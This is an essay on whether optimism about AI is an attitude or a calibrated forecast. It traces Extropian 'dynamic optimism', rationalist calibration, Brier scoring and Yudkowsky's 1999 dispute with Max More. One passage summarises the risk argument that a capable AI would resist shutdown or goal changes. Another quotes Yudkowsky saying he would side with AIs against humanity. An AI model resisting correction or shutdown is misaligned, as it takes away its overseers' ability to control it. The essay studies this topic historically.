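# Dynamic optimism and calibrated belief in the dispute over AI risk

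## What separates optimism as an attitude from a calibrated belief?

Optimism about artificial intelligence (AI) can be an estimate that the technology will turn out well, or an attitude toward the future that does not depend on any estimate. Two communities that grew up partly on the same mailing list treated optimism very differently. The Extropians, a 1990s movement of transhumanists (people who want to use technology to overcome human biological limits), counted optimism among their principles because they thought it leads people to act. The rationalists, who gathered around two blogs in the 2000s, treat accurate belief as a discipline and hold that expectations about AI must follow the evidence. Whether these positions contradict each other depends a good deal on what "optimism" means.

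Someone who says "I am an optimist about AI" may be stating a forecast, reporting a habit of attention, making a commitment to act or taking a public stance. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google, told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2025 that he was "optimistic on the p(doom) scenarios" and that the underlying risk was "actually pretty high", according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025). P(doom) is a person's stated probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Pichai's two statements are in tension if he was giving a forecast, but they are easily compatible if he was describing his temperament or his intentions.

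Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, was making a forecast in September 2026 when he gave a "0% chance" that AI would end the world by 2030. He was answering Evan Hubinger, a former alignment lead at the AI company Anthropic, who put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang says there is '0% chance' AI destroys the world*. The two men chose different periods, so a danger that arrives after 2030 would not prove Huang wrong. A forecast should change when the evidence changes. Fortune (2026) reported that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who had felt "desperate" about the risks, saw a possible fix by January 2026 and had become more optimistic. That kind of optimism should shrink again if the fix looks worse next year.

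Optimism as an attitude is a habit of attention, and it doesn't assign a probability to anything. Two engineers may agree that a project has a one-in-three chance of working and still spend the afternoon differently, one going over the ways it could fail and the other looking for a part they could build by Friday. Over time, though, the habit can distort a person's estimates, because someone who mostly looks for opportunities will mostly find opportunities, and may then assume that what they found is representative.

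The clearest statement of the commitment to act is *Descriptive vs. prescriptive optimism*, a 2020 essay by Jason Crawford on his blog, The Roots of Progress. Crawford defines descriptive optimism as the expectation that good things will happen, and he argues that external facts settle it. It varies with the subject, and he was mildly optimistic about the effort against coronavirus but fairly pessimistic about American politics. Prescriptive optimism is the decision to work for good outcomes, an internal choice that a person can make in a cheerful mood or a grim one. Crawford thinks descriptive optimism alone can breed complacency, while people who expect bad outcomes but still work for good ones need grit. He describes this combination with the motto "pessimism of the intellect, optimism of the will", borrowed from the novelist Romain Rolland and the Marxist Antonio Gramsci.

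People also express optimism to influence others. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, once tweeted that techno-optimism was "the only good solution to our current problems", a line Thierer quotes in *A Case for Innovation and Optimism*. Altman was recommending an outlook, since an estimate of the future can't solve problems, and he complained in the same tweet that expressing that outlook had become a radical act. TechRadar's *'We can't get it back'* describes him as optimistic about AI while he sets out two ways it could go badly wrong: people lose control of the future to far more capable systems, or one person, company or country becomes much too powerful. Optimism of this kind is weak evidence of how likely the speaker privately thinks a good outcome is, and weaker still when the speaker sells the technology.

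John Danaher's *Techno-Optimism* (2022) finds very little agreement among philosophers on whether optimism is best understood as a belief, a motivation or a "can-do" attitude. Danaher defines it as a stance, a set of attitudes and beliefs that a person actively maintains over time, committed to the view that the good prevails over the bad. Nobody can be an optimist by willpower alone on this definition, because optimism includes a belief. Crawford's grim worker, who expects to lose and works anyway, seems to fit the definition poorly.

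Optimism as an attitude still involves some belief. Danaher grades optimistic belief by strength, from certainty that the good will prevail to the bare possibility that it could, perhaps with a lot of work and luck. He also raises the idea that if a good future is possible and people can help bring it about, they may have reason to stay optimistic because optimism encourages the work. This suggests that the attitude requires only the belief that effort has some chance of making a difference. Rolland would have rejected even this requirement, since the bravery he admired "does not need to hope to undertake". A person who puts the chance of disaster at 5% and one who puts it at 80% can both meet the requirement, so the attitude places almost no constraint on the forecast.

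### Extropians, rationalists and accelerationists

Max More, a philosopher who had moved from Britain to California, and Tom Bell, who wrote as Tom Morrow, published the first issue of the magazine *Extropy* in 1988. They used "extropy" as a metaphorical opposite of entropy, standing for intelligence, order, vitality and the capacity to improve. *Next Steps*, the Extropy Institute's closing letter, dates their founding of the institute to 1990, while Bostrom (2005), in *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, gives 1992. The Observer (1995) described a loose association of programmers, philosophy graduates, scientists and libertarians crammed into a flat in Culver City and devoted to "boundless growth". The institute lasted until 2006, when its president, Natasha Vita-More, told members in *Extropy Institute's Future* (2006) that the board had voted to close it.

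The Extropians are hard to fault for bad forecasting because they did not present their creed as a set of forecasts. On its website, the Extropy Institute described the Principles of Extropy as an evolving framework of "attitudes, values, and standards" and said it was not trying to specify particular beliefs. One of the early principles was dynamic optimism, a positive, active and rational attitude meant to create the conditions for success. The principle was later renamed practical optimism, and its 2003 wording, reprinted in José Luis Cordeiro's *The Principles of Extropy*, speaks of "fueling action with positive expectations". An expectation is a belief about what will happen, so that phrase already ties the attitude to an estimate. The same list includes a principle of rational thinking, which favours reason over blind faith. More and his colleagues evidently thought that one person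 could be both optimistic and rational.

The institute started an email list in 1991, which Bostrom judged perhaps the most important thing the organisation did. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* names Bostrom, the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, later the best-known writer on the dangers of AI, among the list's notable members. Yudkowsky wrote there that most people cannot think coherently about technologies too many "shock levels" beyond what they know, and he started another list, SL4, for the most shocking ones. In the memoir *My recollection of how this all got started*, a participant recalls that the main subject on SL4 was whether artificial general intelligence, AI able to do the full range of human intellectual work, would be safe or dangerous by default. Yudkowsky said it would be dangerous, and he eventually persuaded the participant, though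 not everyone.

Yudkowsky also lost patience with how his correspondents reasoned. According to LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong*, he turned to teaching the reasoning skills he thought AI safety work required after he had tried and failed to teach people Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in light of new evidence, and after AI safety had progressed more slowly than he wanted. He and Hanson started the blog Overcoming Bias in November 2006, and his posts became the basis for the community site LessWrong in February 2009. According to *A Brief History of LessWrong*, contributors to Overcoming Bias wrote about making beliefs more accurate despite biases such as overconfidence and wishful thinking. They were training people to distrust positive expectations, although their movement descended from one that had asked its members to hold them.

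The argument about AI risk that these writers took up is roughly that a system far more capable than people, pursuing goals its makers specified imperfectly, would have reason to resist being switched off or having its goals changed, since either would stop it from achieving them. On this view, giving such a system the full range of human values is very hard, and a capable enough one might do irreversible damage before anyone could correct it. Sceptics such as the computer scientist Yann LeCun reply that superintelligent machines need not have any drive to preserve themselves. Rationalists began to write p(doom) as shorthand for the probability of a catastrophic outcome, apparently after a 2009 LessWrong comment, and the term spread in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4. People do not all use it for the same event. Asked for his p(doom), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave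 a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", Axios reported, a description that could include outcomes well short of extinction.

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, began online in 2022 to counter this kind of worry. Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who posted as BasedBeffJezos, co-founded it. Its supporters want people to build AI and other technology as fast as possible, see unrestricted technological progress as the answer to poverty, war and climate change, and call their opponents "doomers" or "decels", short for decelerationists. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote a manifesto expressing this outlook in 2023, and he and the e/acc movement revived optimism almost as a duty.

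### Calibration and the Brier score

A forecaster is calibrated if their stated probabilities match how often the events happen. For example, about 70% of the events they give a 70% chance should happen. Calibration is a property of a whole set of forecasts. A single forecast of 70% can't be calibrated or miscalibrated, because the event either happens or doesn't.

Single statements can still earn a score. The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed the usual one in 1950, and for a yes-or-no event it is

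(p − o)²

where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible result, for someone who was certain and wrong. Over many forecasts one takes the average.

Suppose someone's evidence supports a 20% chance of disaster. She can say 20%, lower it to 5% out of hope, or raise it to 35% out of gloom. The last column weights the two possible scores by the probabilities her evidence supports, 20% for disaster and 80% for no disaster.

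| Stated chance | Score if disaster happens | Score if it does not | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| 5% | 0.9025 | 0.0025 | 0.1825 |
| 35% | 0.4225 | 0.1225 | 0.1825 |

In general, if q is the probability that the evidence supports and p is the forecast, the expected score is q(1 − q) + (p − q)². The first term comes from the uncertainty of the event, and the forecaster cannot change it. The second is the penalty for reporting something other than q, here 0.15², or 0.0225, and it is zero only when p equals q. A forecaster who wants a low score therefore does best to report honestly. Errors of the same size towards hope or gloom add the same penalty, so the arithmetic does not favour pessimists.

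The Brier score has weaknesses that bear on AI. In four cases out of five the disaster in this example does not happen, and the person who said 5% then scores 0.0025, beating the person who said 20%, who scores 0.04. Shading a forecast reliably worsens the score only over many forecasts, and a world-ending event does not offer many. The score is also lenient near zero. If the evidence supports 2% and a forecaster says 0%, the expected loss is only 0.0004, but the difference between a 2% chance of catastrophe and none would matter a great deal to a government deciding whether to pay for precautions. Some forecasters prefer a logarithmic score because it gives an infinite penalty to anyone who says 0% and then sees the event happen.

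Calibration is not enough either, because a calibrated forecast may not distinguish one case from another. Suppose it rains in a town on 60 days out of 200. One forecaster says 30% every morning. He is calibrated, but his forecast doesn't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella. A second forecaster says 90% on 50 of the days, of which 45 are wet, and 10% on the other 150, of which 15 are wet. She is also calibrated, but she can tell the days apart, and her average Brier score is 0.09 against his 0.21 (lower is better). The optimist who says that new technologies have mostly turned out well is like the first forecaster. He may have the base rate right (which technologies to count is open to dispute), but he hasn't said whether AI is one of the exceptions.

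A forecaster can be hopeful, but her expected score gets worse if she lets hope change her forecast. An Extropian might answer that this is worth it if hope gets people working. Suppose it does, and the work lowers the chance of disaster from 20% to 15%. A person who has talked herself into saying 5% now has an expected score of 0.1375, which is better than the 0.16 she would have had by reporting honestly in the more dangerous world. But if she had done the same work and said 15%, her expected score would be 0.1275, and she would also have the right figure when deciding which precautions to take. This comparison assumes that someone can adopt the optimistic attitude without changing her forecast, which may not be possible.

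## What did the Extropians mean by dynamic optimism?

Max More traced dynamic optimism back to the protest meetings of his student years at Oxford in the mid-1980s. In *Dynamic Optimism* (1997), his fullest account of the idea, he describes a college room full of angry students, one of whom proposes a protest against companies that invested in South Africa. A decade earlier the protesters had opposed nuclear power and pollution, and now they opposed apartheid, hunger and Margaret Thatcher. More decided that the cause hardly mattered to them, and that they had "adopted protest as an approach to life" and complained about problems without looking for solutions. This is ungenerous to the campaign against apartheid, since getting companies to pull out of South Africa was a proposed solution, but it shows what More wanted optimism to replace.

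More saw a danger in optimism too. People who assure themselves that everything will turn out well have no reason to act, and he called their outlook passive optimism. Dynamic optimism was his attempt to keep an optimist's energy while making the optimist responsible for the result.

More dated the first version of the essay to 1990 but gave two different issues of *Extropy* for it. The header of the 1997 text gives issue 8, but when More (1997) announced the rewritten version on the Extropians' mailing list that May, he gave issue 6. Issue 8 is almost certainly right, because Reboil's *Extropy*, a wiki page of the magazine's contents, lists the essay in issue 8 and the first set of Extropian Principles in issue 6. But 1990 looks too early. Bour's *On Max More's Extropianism* (2022) dates issue 6 to the summer of 1990, and a subscriber looking for another article from issue 8 dated that issue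 to winter 1991–92.

### The attitude and the forecast

More thinks a person can be both an optimist and a realist, though some people who call themselves realists deny being either optimists or pessimists. His reason is that optimism involves both a belief and an attitude. The belief is that life will get better, which More calls "a purely factual belief" that is either right or wrong. The attitude, which he set out to teach, is a personal commitment to certain ways of thinking and behaving. He defined dynamic optimism as an active, empowering, constructive attitude that creates the conditions for success "by focusing and acting on possibilities and opportunities". The definition does not include an estimate of how likely success is.

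More is less clear about whether an optimist must also hold the factual belief. He first writes that an optimist is saying more than that life will improve, which makes the forecast part of optimism. Then he writes that optimism and pessimism involve commitments and "not detached estimates of the objective probability" of good and bad events, which seems to leave the forecast out. If the forecast is part of optimism, someone who learns that the future looks worse than she thought has to become less of an optimist; otherwise she can remain as optimistic as before.

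More's earlier version of the essay, which Pavel Šuchmann translated into Czech as *Dynamický optimismus* (1998), is clearer. In it, More says that optimism is more than an estimate of probability, but that every kind of optimism includes positive expectations about the future. He borrowed the term "psycho-epistemological", which he admitted was ugly, from the novelist Ayn Rand to describe optimism as involving both a person's psychology and how she comes to know things. He dropped the term when he rewrote the essay for a wider readership, but he kept the claim that the nature of the world is such that realistic people "must normally be optimistic". Readers can ask whether this is true, and of which parts of the world. "Normally" allows for exceptions, but More doesn't explain how to recognise them.

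### The twelve characteristics

Max More lists twelve characteristics of the dynamic optimist. Five concern how a person interprets experience: selective focus, refraining from complaining, questioning limits, a sense of abundance, and humour. The other seven concern how a person influences outcomes: rationality, self-improvement, experimentation, self-confidence, self-worth, personal responsibility, and choosing one's environment. More warns against taking the division too seriously, because some characteristics would fit in either group.

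The earlier version of the essay listed only eight characteristics, and More grouped them differently. Any optimist, even a passive one, could show selective focus, stoicism, questioning of limits and high energy, while self-improvement, experiment, self-confidence and responsibility belonged to the dynamic optimist. When he rewrote the essay, he added humour, self-worth and the choice of environment, and made rationality, which had been part of the definition, a separate characteristic.

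He is right that even a perfectly rational person has to choose what to look at, because reality is too large for anyone to attend to all of it. Dynamic optimists choose mainly what brings them joy, encouragement or something constructive to do. One person admires a well-tailored suit while another sees only a tiny hole in the jacket. More insists that this doesn't mean ignoring warnings. If your back is sore, you look for a remedy and still enjoy the film you're watching. The optimist attends to the bad side of life only as far as this helps her move ahead, and she interprets what she can't avoid in a useful way. A parent, for example, can treat a child's irresponsible behaviour as a chance to become better at communicating. But the need to be selective doesn't imply that everyone should focus on what is encouraging. A safety inspector also has to be selective, and her job is to look for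 faults.

Optimists also question limits. More grants that some limits are real, since nobody can jump unaided to the moon, run faster than light or make a million dollars by saying "Shazam!" But he thinks very few goals outside physics can be proven impossible, and the optimist challenges a supposed limit until someone demonstrates it convincingly. She also asks whether the limit depends on the setting, since a person who can't make a fortune in a small town might make one in a city. In the earlier version, only something as solid as Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a mathematical proof about what formal systems cannot prove, would stop an optimist. She might accept the second law of thermodynamics but reject the inference that endless life is impossible. More was thinking of Extropian goals such as living past 120, leaving the Earth and becoming more than human, and he was especially suspicious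 of limits that people call natural or sacred.

This advice is useful for deciding what to investigate, but it's a poor guide to what to expect. Very few things are provably impossible, but many are unlikely, and a person choosing between two projects needs to know how unlikely each is to succeed. More's evidence doesn't help her estimate that. He writes that we can find people who achieved almost any improbable goal, but far more people may have tried and failed, and they are harder to find because few books celebrate them.

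The remaining habits of interpretation are mostly ways to avoid wasting energy. The optimist doesn't complain that life is unfair, since nobody built the world for her benefit, and she mentions bad events only to help someone or to look for a solution. She assumes that one person can succeed without anyone else losing. She also restates her opposition to something as support for its alternative, so that she is for liberty rather than against government. Humour helps her notice when she is being dogmatic.

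Rationality is the most important of the characteristics that influence outcomes, because it restrains the others. More describes it as "apportioning our belief according to the evidence", not committing to unsupported beliefs even when we want them to be true, and being willing to revise what we believe. The rational optimist keeps her wishes separate from her understanding as far as she can, and examines her own motives as critically as the world. The founders of LessWrong could have endorsed this entire description.

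The optimist takes calculated risks when she experiments, and she remembers that sticking with an inadequate method is also risky. More allows that she may be bad at particular tasks, such as changing a nappy, but she is generally confident that she can learn what she needs. She builds this confidence by repeatedly succeeding at learning and solving problems. An inspiring picture of who she could become motivates her to improve herself. Believing that she deserves to succeed makes all this easier, though More doesn't think it strictly necessary.

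Personal responsibility means accepting that results depend on one's own effort. More rejects the New Age idea that people entirely create their own reality, but he describes government programmes as a temptation for people to give up control of their lives. In the earlier version, he suggested that this characteristic partly explained why Extropians were almost always libertarians. Readers who aren't libertarians may reasonably wonder how much of this characteristic belongs to optimism.

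More tells optimists to spend their time with people who inspire and support them, and to change jobs if necessary to get away from people who discourage them. He warns that people who hear only agreement fall into "a distorted view of the world", so optimists also need critics. Even hostile criticism can be useful, though it is harder to learn from. Later in the essay, however, he recommends critics who share one's commitments, because testing ideas on a group fundamentally opposed to one's goals is "neither encouraging nor enlightening". Such critics are less likely to tell an Extropian that extending life is a mistaken goal than that his plan for doing it won't work.

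### Passive optimism and the slide into dogma

The passive optimist expects something outside himself, such as a god, his parents or the government, to make things better. Certainty makes this worse, because someone who is sure of a good outcome has no reason to work for it or to look for evidence against it. In the earlier version More called this attitude faith and used death as his example. The believer deals with the fear of death by believing in an afterlife, while the dynamic optimist exercises, studies diet and looks into cryonics, the preservation of people at very low temperatures after death in the hope that later medicine can revive them.

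Both kinds of optimist may hope for the same future, so More needed a way to tell them apart. He conceded that "we cannot draw a sharp, unmistakable dividing line". The strength of a belief doesn't settle the matter, because faith can be weak and ordinary beliefs can be very strong. He was very sure that he lived in Southern California, and there was nothing dogmatic about that. More gave readers some questions to put to themselves, which come to roughly these:

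- Do you refuse to look at evidence that things are going badly, or do you look at it and then decline to brood?
- Have you stopped looking for ways to improve?
- Have you made real progress towards your goals, or do you keep telling yourself that you will start soon?
- Do you go to the same book, or the same few sources, for every answer?
- Are you sitting back because you think someone else will take care of it?

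He also recommended regular sessions for reviewing one's goals and methods, and showing one's ideas to a group that is friendly but critical.

These are sensible checks on complacency but weaker checks on error, because a person can be busy, curious and hard-working and still be badly wrong about the odds. The question about progress comes closest to checking for error, but More never asks the optimist to write down what she expects and compare it with what happens. The omission is a little surprising because the essay first appeared in issue 8, where Reboil lists it just after Robin Hanson's "Idea Futures: Encouraging an Honest Consensus", a proposal to let people bet on disputed questions so that the market odds would show what they really believed.

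### Encouraging thoughts and evidence

More asks his readers to apportion belief to the evidence and also to dwell on encouraging thoughts. A person can do both if dwelling on a thought affects only how she feels. For example, the filmgoer with the sore back still knows how sore it is. But More also lets encouraging thoughts affect what the optimist concludes. He writes that when her life is going well, she often takes this as a sign that it will continue to go well, and that strong progress with an exercise routine can be a sign that she will overcome her money troubles.

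More treats bad news differently. In one of his examples, a woman does badly at her first job interview and concludes that nobody will ever employ her. He advises her to see the failure as a particular event that need not be part of a pattern, and to practise for the next interview. He is right that she has overreacted, and that her belief could come true if it stopped her from applying. But he discourages her from treating a failed interview as evidence about other interviews, even though he treats success at the gym as evidence about a bank balance.

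Suppose she thinks it equally likely that her chance of an offer at each interview is 30% or 10%, which averages to 20%. One offer should raise that average to 25%, and one rejection should lower it to about 19%. A single rejection is weak evidence, so More is nearly right to dismiss it. But after ten rejections in a row, with no change in how she prepares, the average should fall to 11.5%. If she counts the offers and ignores the rejections, her estimate can only go up.

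*The Extropian Principles*, version 2.6 of the movement's creed, describes dynamic optimism as "fueling dynamic action with positive expectations" (More, 1996). In the essay, More likewise says that optimists tackle a task because they expect to enjoy it and make progress, that their effort brings progress, and that the progress justifies more optimism. Another difficulty with this account is that an optimist whose expectations follow the evidence will have least energy when her prospects are poor, which may be when effort matters most. If she keeps her expectations high anyway, she has stopped apportioning belief to the evidence.

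More could reply that the expectation concerns the optimist's own abilities. She expects to be able to learn and make some difference, and her past successes are evidence for this. This modest belief is compatible with a bleak forecast. It fits his statement in the Principles that people are capable of improving life through their own efforts, but not the bolder sentences of the essay, in which the dynamic optimist "believes he can and will bring about what he wants" and people can achieve "almost anything we can conceive". He supports these large forecasts only with inspiring examples and with studies of optimistic salesmen, students, athletes and patients.

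More had a better answer in the earlier version but left it out of the later one. There he wrote that a dynamic optimist prefers not to believe a complex or uncertain theory, and instead adopts it as a working hypothesis, a tool that may or may not describe reality accurately. He added that a theory can be useful without being true. His example was the Newtonian idea of mass, which he called false even though it had produced a huge number of correct predictions. In the same way, a researcher could work on the hypothesis that ageing is curable without being confident that it is, and still base her beliefs on the evidence.

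### From dynamic to practical optimism

In November 1996 a subscriber to the Extropians' mailing list asked "Just what the hell is Dynamic Optimism?" and whether a person could have too much of it. More (1996) told him to read the essay first. Another subscriber called it optimism with force behind it, which made people try to achieve progress instead of waiting for it. A third subscriber thought that dynamic optimists should not let their outlook depend on the suffering of distant strangers, and would do others more good by concentrating on opportunities.

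Ira Brodsky (1996) doubted that the idea was very new. He compared it to the teaching of Dale Carnegie, author of *How to Win Friends and Influence People*, to est, a 1970s self-improvement seminar, and to Carlos Castaneda, who wrote about a sorcerer's lessons. Most of all, he said it was common sense. A subscriber signing as QueeneMUSE (1996) agreed with most of this but objected to the comparison with Castaneda, whose followers seemed to deal in "mumbo jumbo".

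Brodsky seems to have meant the comparison kindly, but other Extropians did not want to sound like a sales seminar. In July 1997 Damien Broderick, an Australian science-fiction writer, recommended the name "critical optimism", in lower case because he considered capital letters a mark of crackpots. More (1997) thanked him and agreed that people who overuse capitals look like loons. Some subscribers still valued the idea. That September one of them wrote that the pace of change was leaving her behind and that she would be lucky to be alive in five years. Dan Fabulich replied by posting the whole of More's essay, which he said was what made extropy great for him.

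The name came up again in September 1998, when More circulated a draft of version 3.0 of the Principles. Broderick thought that outside physics the word "dynamic" reeked of "bogosity". Damien Sullivan (1998), who quoted the remark, had once tried to explain Extropianism by reciting the Principles and thought he had sounded like a cult member. He preferred to describe Extropianism as "Enlightenment plus Darwin and Turing". More (1998) had met many people who liked "dynamic", but he accepted that it reminded others of "dynamic tension", the exercise method that the bodybuilder Charles Atlas sold by mail order. He rejected "active" because it did not suggest rationality and proposed "practical", which he thought sounded active and critical without New Age overtones.

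Broderick (1998) found "practical" musty and Victorian and went back to "critical optimism". Sullivan liked that name because it sounded like an oxymoron and might make people stop and ask, though he noted that he had no experimental support for this. More kept "practical" and wrote in the new version that practical optimism "means critical optimism". The revision made the movement's mnemonic, "Best do it so!", obsolete. *Selected Items from the Extropianism FAQ* explains that it stood for Boundless Expansion, Self-Transformation, Dynamic Optimism, Intelligent Technology and Spontaneous Order.

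As well as changing the name, More made the claims about the future steadily more cautious in *The Extropian Principles* (1998) and *Principles of Extropy* (2003).

| | Version 2.6 (1996) | Version 3.0 (1998) | Version 3.11 (2003) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Dynamic optimism | Practical optimism | Practical optimism, or "proaction" |
| Ancient human ailments | Extropians foresee "potent antidotes" | Extropians foresee "potent antidotes" | Optimists have "a commitment to discovering potent remedies" |
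| Progress | "we project continuing progress" | "we project and encourage continuing progress" | "we can project and encourage continuing progress" |
| What reaching one's goals requires | "only" self-belief, hard work and willingness to revise strategies | The same, without "only" | The same as in 1998 |
| What Extropians say when others say "enough" | "Forward! Upward! Outward!" | "Forward! Upward! Outward!" | "let's try again with a fresh approach" |

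The change to the passage on ailments is the most important, because foreseeing a cure is a forecast, which may be false, while a commitment to discovering one only states an intention. In 1996 More had also mentioned that some Extropians expected a Singularity, a time of change so fast that nobody can accurately foresee life beyond it. That idea fit awkwardly with an optimistic forecast. He removed the mention in 1998. In the same revision he made rational thinking a separate principle, having previously discussed reason mainly under self-transformation, and warned Extropians against the human tendency to defend any comfortable explanation.

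More kept part of the forecast in the 2003 version. He still wrote that practical optimism entails an optimistic view of the future, and he kept the phrase about positive expectations, adding that individuals and organisations should be "tirelessly proactive". But when Eliezer Yudkowsky attacked dynamic optimism in January 1999, More had answered that the principle had a new name and did not imply a future without dangers.

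A decade after the last revision, More (2013), in *The Philosophy of Transhumanism*, described transhumanists as generally optimistic about improving the human condition but denied that they had to believe in inevitable progress. He wrote that the technologies that could improve human nature could also do great damage, intentionally or accidentally, and he thought a commitment to rationality required people to acknowledge uncertainty and ward off risks. He noted that one or two transhumanist writers had questioned some interpretations of practical optimism. He also found a remarkable number of transhumanists preoccupied with avoiding their own cognitive biases, most evidently on the blogs Overcoming Bias and LessWrong.

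## Why did Eliezer Yudkowsky reject dynamic optimism?

When Eliezer Yudkowsky attacked dynamic optimism in January 1999, he was nineteen and thought technology would probably kill everyone. He believed that people in that much danger should think mainly about the danger, and that the Extropians' attitude encouraged them to think about the rewards instead. He feared another technology more than AI, which he was counting on to save the world. He only later came to see AI as the main threat.

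The argument grew out of a thread on the Extropians' mailing list called "Singularity: Just Say No!" A subscriber named Chris Wolcomb complained that the most fervent believers in the Singularity seemed proud that it would make everything human irrelevant. He thought the Singularity was as likely to erase people as to enhance them. Billy Brown (1999), who quoted the complaint, replied that people could not control whether an AI would suddenly become superintelligent, because this depended on natural facts such as how hard it is to increase intelligence. He thought the only useful precaution was to make sure that any "seed AI", a program able to improve itself, was sane.

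Yudkowsky was more worried about delay. Early on 18 January he asked whether it wouldn't be ironic if people held back the seed AI and got "smothered in goo" (runaway microscopic machines) when the Singularity would have given them a paradise. Wolcomb quoted that passage the next day. More (1999) quoted another passage from the same message, beginning "Screw dynamic optimism. The future isn't a playground, it's a minefield." Yudkowsky granted that blind panic would kill people even faster than blind enthusiasm, "but blind is blind". He saw no reason for "raving optimism", because people always put new technologies to military use and progress keeps making it cheaper to wipe out human life.

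More told him to find out what dynamic optimism meant before equating it with the raving kind. Half an hour later Yudkowsky (1999) replied by quoting the passage of the principle he disagreed with, in which More wrote that Extropians dismiss gloom and acknowledge problems but don't let them dominate their thinking. He had two objections:

- Negative mental states "invoke a higher order of intelligence" than positive ones. Yudkowsky supported this only by telling More to consider the evolutionary context. Presumably he meant that an animal in danger had to think well to survive, while a contented one could afford mistakes.
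- Problems should dominate our thinking. People should first worry about surviving and reaching the Singularity, and only then about creating the Culture, the utopian civilisation of Iain M. Banks's novels.

Yudkowsky also accused optimists of "blathering about the rewards" while refusing to acknowledge the dangers, especially deliberate misuse. This was unfair to the passage he had just quoted, which explicitly acknowledges problems. But he and More disagreed about how much attention problems deserve. Neither of Yudkowsky's objections depends on a forecast, so the two could have had this argument even if they had given the same odds of disaster.

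### The replies from Adams and Sandberg

Curt Adams (1999) answered him point by point that afternoon. He had considered the evolutionary context and didn't see that it favoured negative states. He added that the Extropians were rejecting only defeatism, and that fear, panic, concern and worry "certainly have their place". Gloom was also on More's list, so this reading is a little generous. Adams had also thought that the old name suggested the brain-dead optimism of pep talks and sales seminars. But he knew of nobody in that earlier discussion who believed the Extropy Institute meant it that way, and he thought More had solved the problem by changing "dynamic" to "practical".

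Adams disagreed with the claim that problems should dominate our thinking, and replied that potential solutions and opportunities should. The difference is small when a problem has an obvious solution, because people must notice the problem before they can look for the solution. It matters more when a danger has no known remedy. Someone who mostly thinks about solutions may then drop the subject because they see nothing encouraging to work on, though someone who only broods on the danger won't find a remedy either.

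Adams also said that enthusiasm made him more intelligent, since he was "amazingly more productive when enthused". His experience is some evidence that enthusiasm increases output, but a programmer may write more code without getting better at noticing errors. Yudkowsky's claim was about the quality of thought, and he had offered even less evidence for it.

Anders Sandberg, another transhumanist, replied about an hour after Adams. He thought evolution had produced different kinds of intelligence for positive and negative states, because animals face different problems in each. Communication and social life had been especially important in primate and human evolution, and positive moods improve the abilities they require. If he is right, a worried person may be better at spotting a trap but worse at persuading others to avoid it, and a group in danger needs both abilities.

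Sandberg also disputed the order of Yudkowsky's priorities. He argued that people who turned into "humorless nanosurvivalists" while preparing for the Singularity might survive it and still never reach the Culture. He wrote that transhumanism had begun when people realised there might be ways out of the human condition, and that a sane person could be aware of both risks and possibilities. Yudkowsky had a good reason to put survival first, since nobody can build a utopia after extinction, but Sandberg worried about the habits people would acquire in the meantime.

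Yudkowsky ended his message by writing that "someone has to keep track of the threats". That is a much weaker claim than his second objection, because a movement could give that job to a few people and leave everyone else to look for opportunities. Max More could have accepted that division of labour without changing his principle.

Wolcomb listed dynamic optimism and rational planning among the ways people could take responsibility for the future, including for how they built seed AIs. To prevent a nanotechnology disaster, he wanted as many people as possible to have access to the technology as early as possible, so that any malign group would face many benign competitors. This works only if defence is about as easy as attack. Yudkowsky thought attack was far easier and, if so, each additional person with access might destroy the world.

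### What Yudkowsky feared in 1999

Yudkowsky was thinking of molecular nanotechnology, the proposed use of microscopic machines to build things atom by atom. Some of these machines might be able to copy themselves, and in the "grey goo" scenario they get loose and turn the Earth's surface into more of themselves. On 5 January he predicted that researchers would naively publish what they knew and that someone would then use it to destroy the Earth. Brown teased him about his pessimism and assured him that the people at Foresight, a nanotechnology organisation, had thought a good deal about preventing this. Yudkowsky called their proposed defence, "active shields", a pipe dream. He thought the shields might stop malfunctioning machines, but he expected military machines to beat them every time.

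Yudkowsky argued that deterrence would fail once countries could build nanotechnological weapons. These would be more destructive than nuclear weapons, better for a first strike and more profitable to use, and a country could develop them with less warning to its rivals. A nuclear power that saw a rival close to having them might therefore attack first. Brown pointed out that even a nuclear war would only set industry back to its level before the Second World War for a couple of decades, after which the Singularity would still come. Yudkowsky found this reassuring but doubted that humanity would do any better the second time, because he expected the means of building nanotechnology to recover quickly.

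By 25 March, Yudkowsky was giving humanity "no more than a 30% chance of making it, probably less". A subscriber signing as den Otter quoted this estimate and the dates it was based on.

| Event | Earliest date | Most realistic date |
|---|---|---|
| War with nanotechnology | 2003 | Before 2015 |
| Self-improving AI surpasses humanity | 2006 | 2020 |
| A human being becomes superhuman | 2025 | 2040 |

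These dates explain why Yudkowsky was in a hurry. The war comes before the AI in both columns, so AI could arrive first only if its builders were unusually quick or the war came late. He thought that turning a human into a superhuman would take far more advanced nanotechnology than one person would need to destroy the world, so he considered that route hopeless. In *The Plan to Singularity*, he set a target of 2010, preferably 2005, for a self-improving AI, because he thought this was probably the deadline for beating more destructive technologies.

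The war did not happen by 2015, and AI did not surpass humanity by 2020. The 30% estimate is harder to judge because Yudkowsky gave it no deadline, so nobody can give it a Brier score.

Yudkowsky was an unusual pessimist, because he expected humanity to lose but was planning to run an open-source AI project on the scale of Linux to prevent it. At nineteen, with odds of about two to one against him, he was doing what More wanted people to do, which was to acknowledge a problem and then work on it. He was even enthusiastic about AI. In early 2000 he argued that without superintelligence a nanotechnological war would wipe everyone out, and asked in what sense AI was "*not* something to be excited about".

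### Why he trusted AI

Yudkowsky knew that an AI could go wrong. In January 1999, a subscriber claimed that a sane AI would be a greater threat to humanity's insane cultures than an insane one. Yudkowsky answered that an insane AI might be randomly destructive, but that if a sane AI turned against humanity, he would "side with the AIs". He apparently thought a sane superintelligence would have good reasons for whatever it did. A few months earlier, he had written that he trusted humans even less than AIs.

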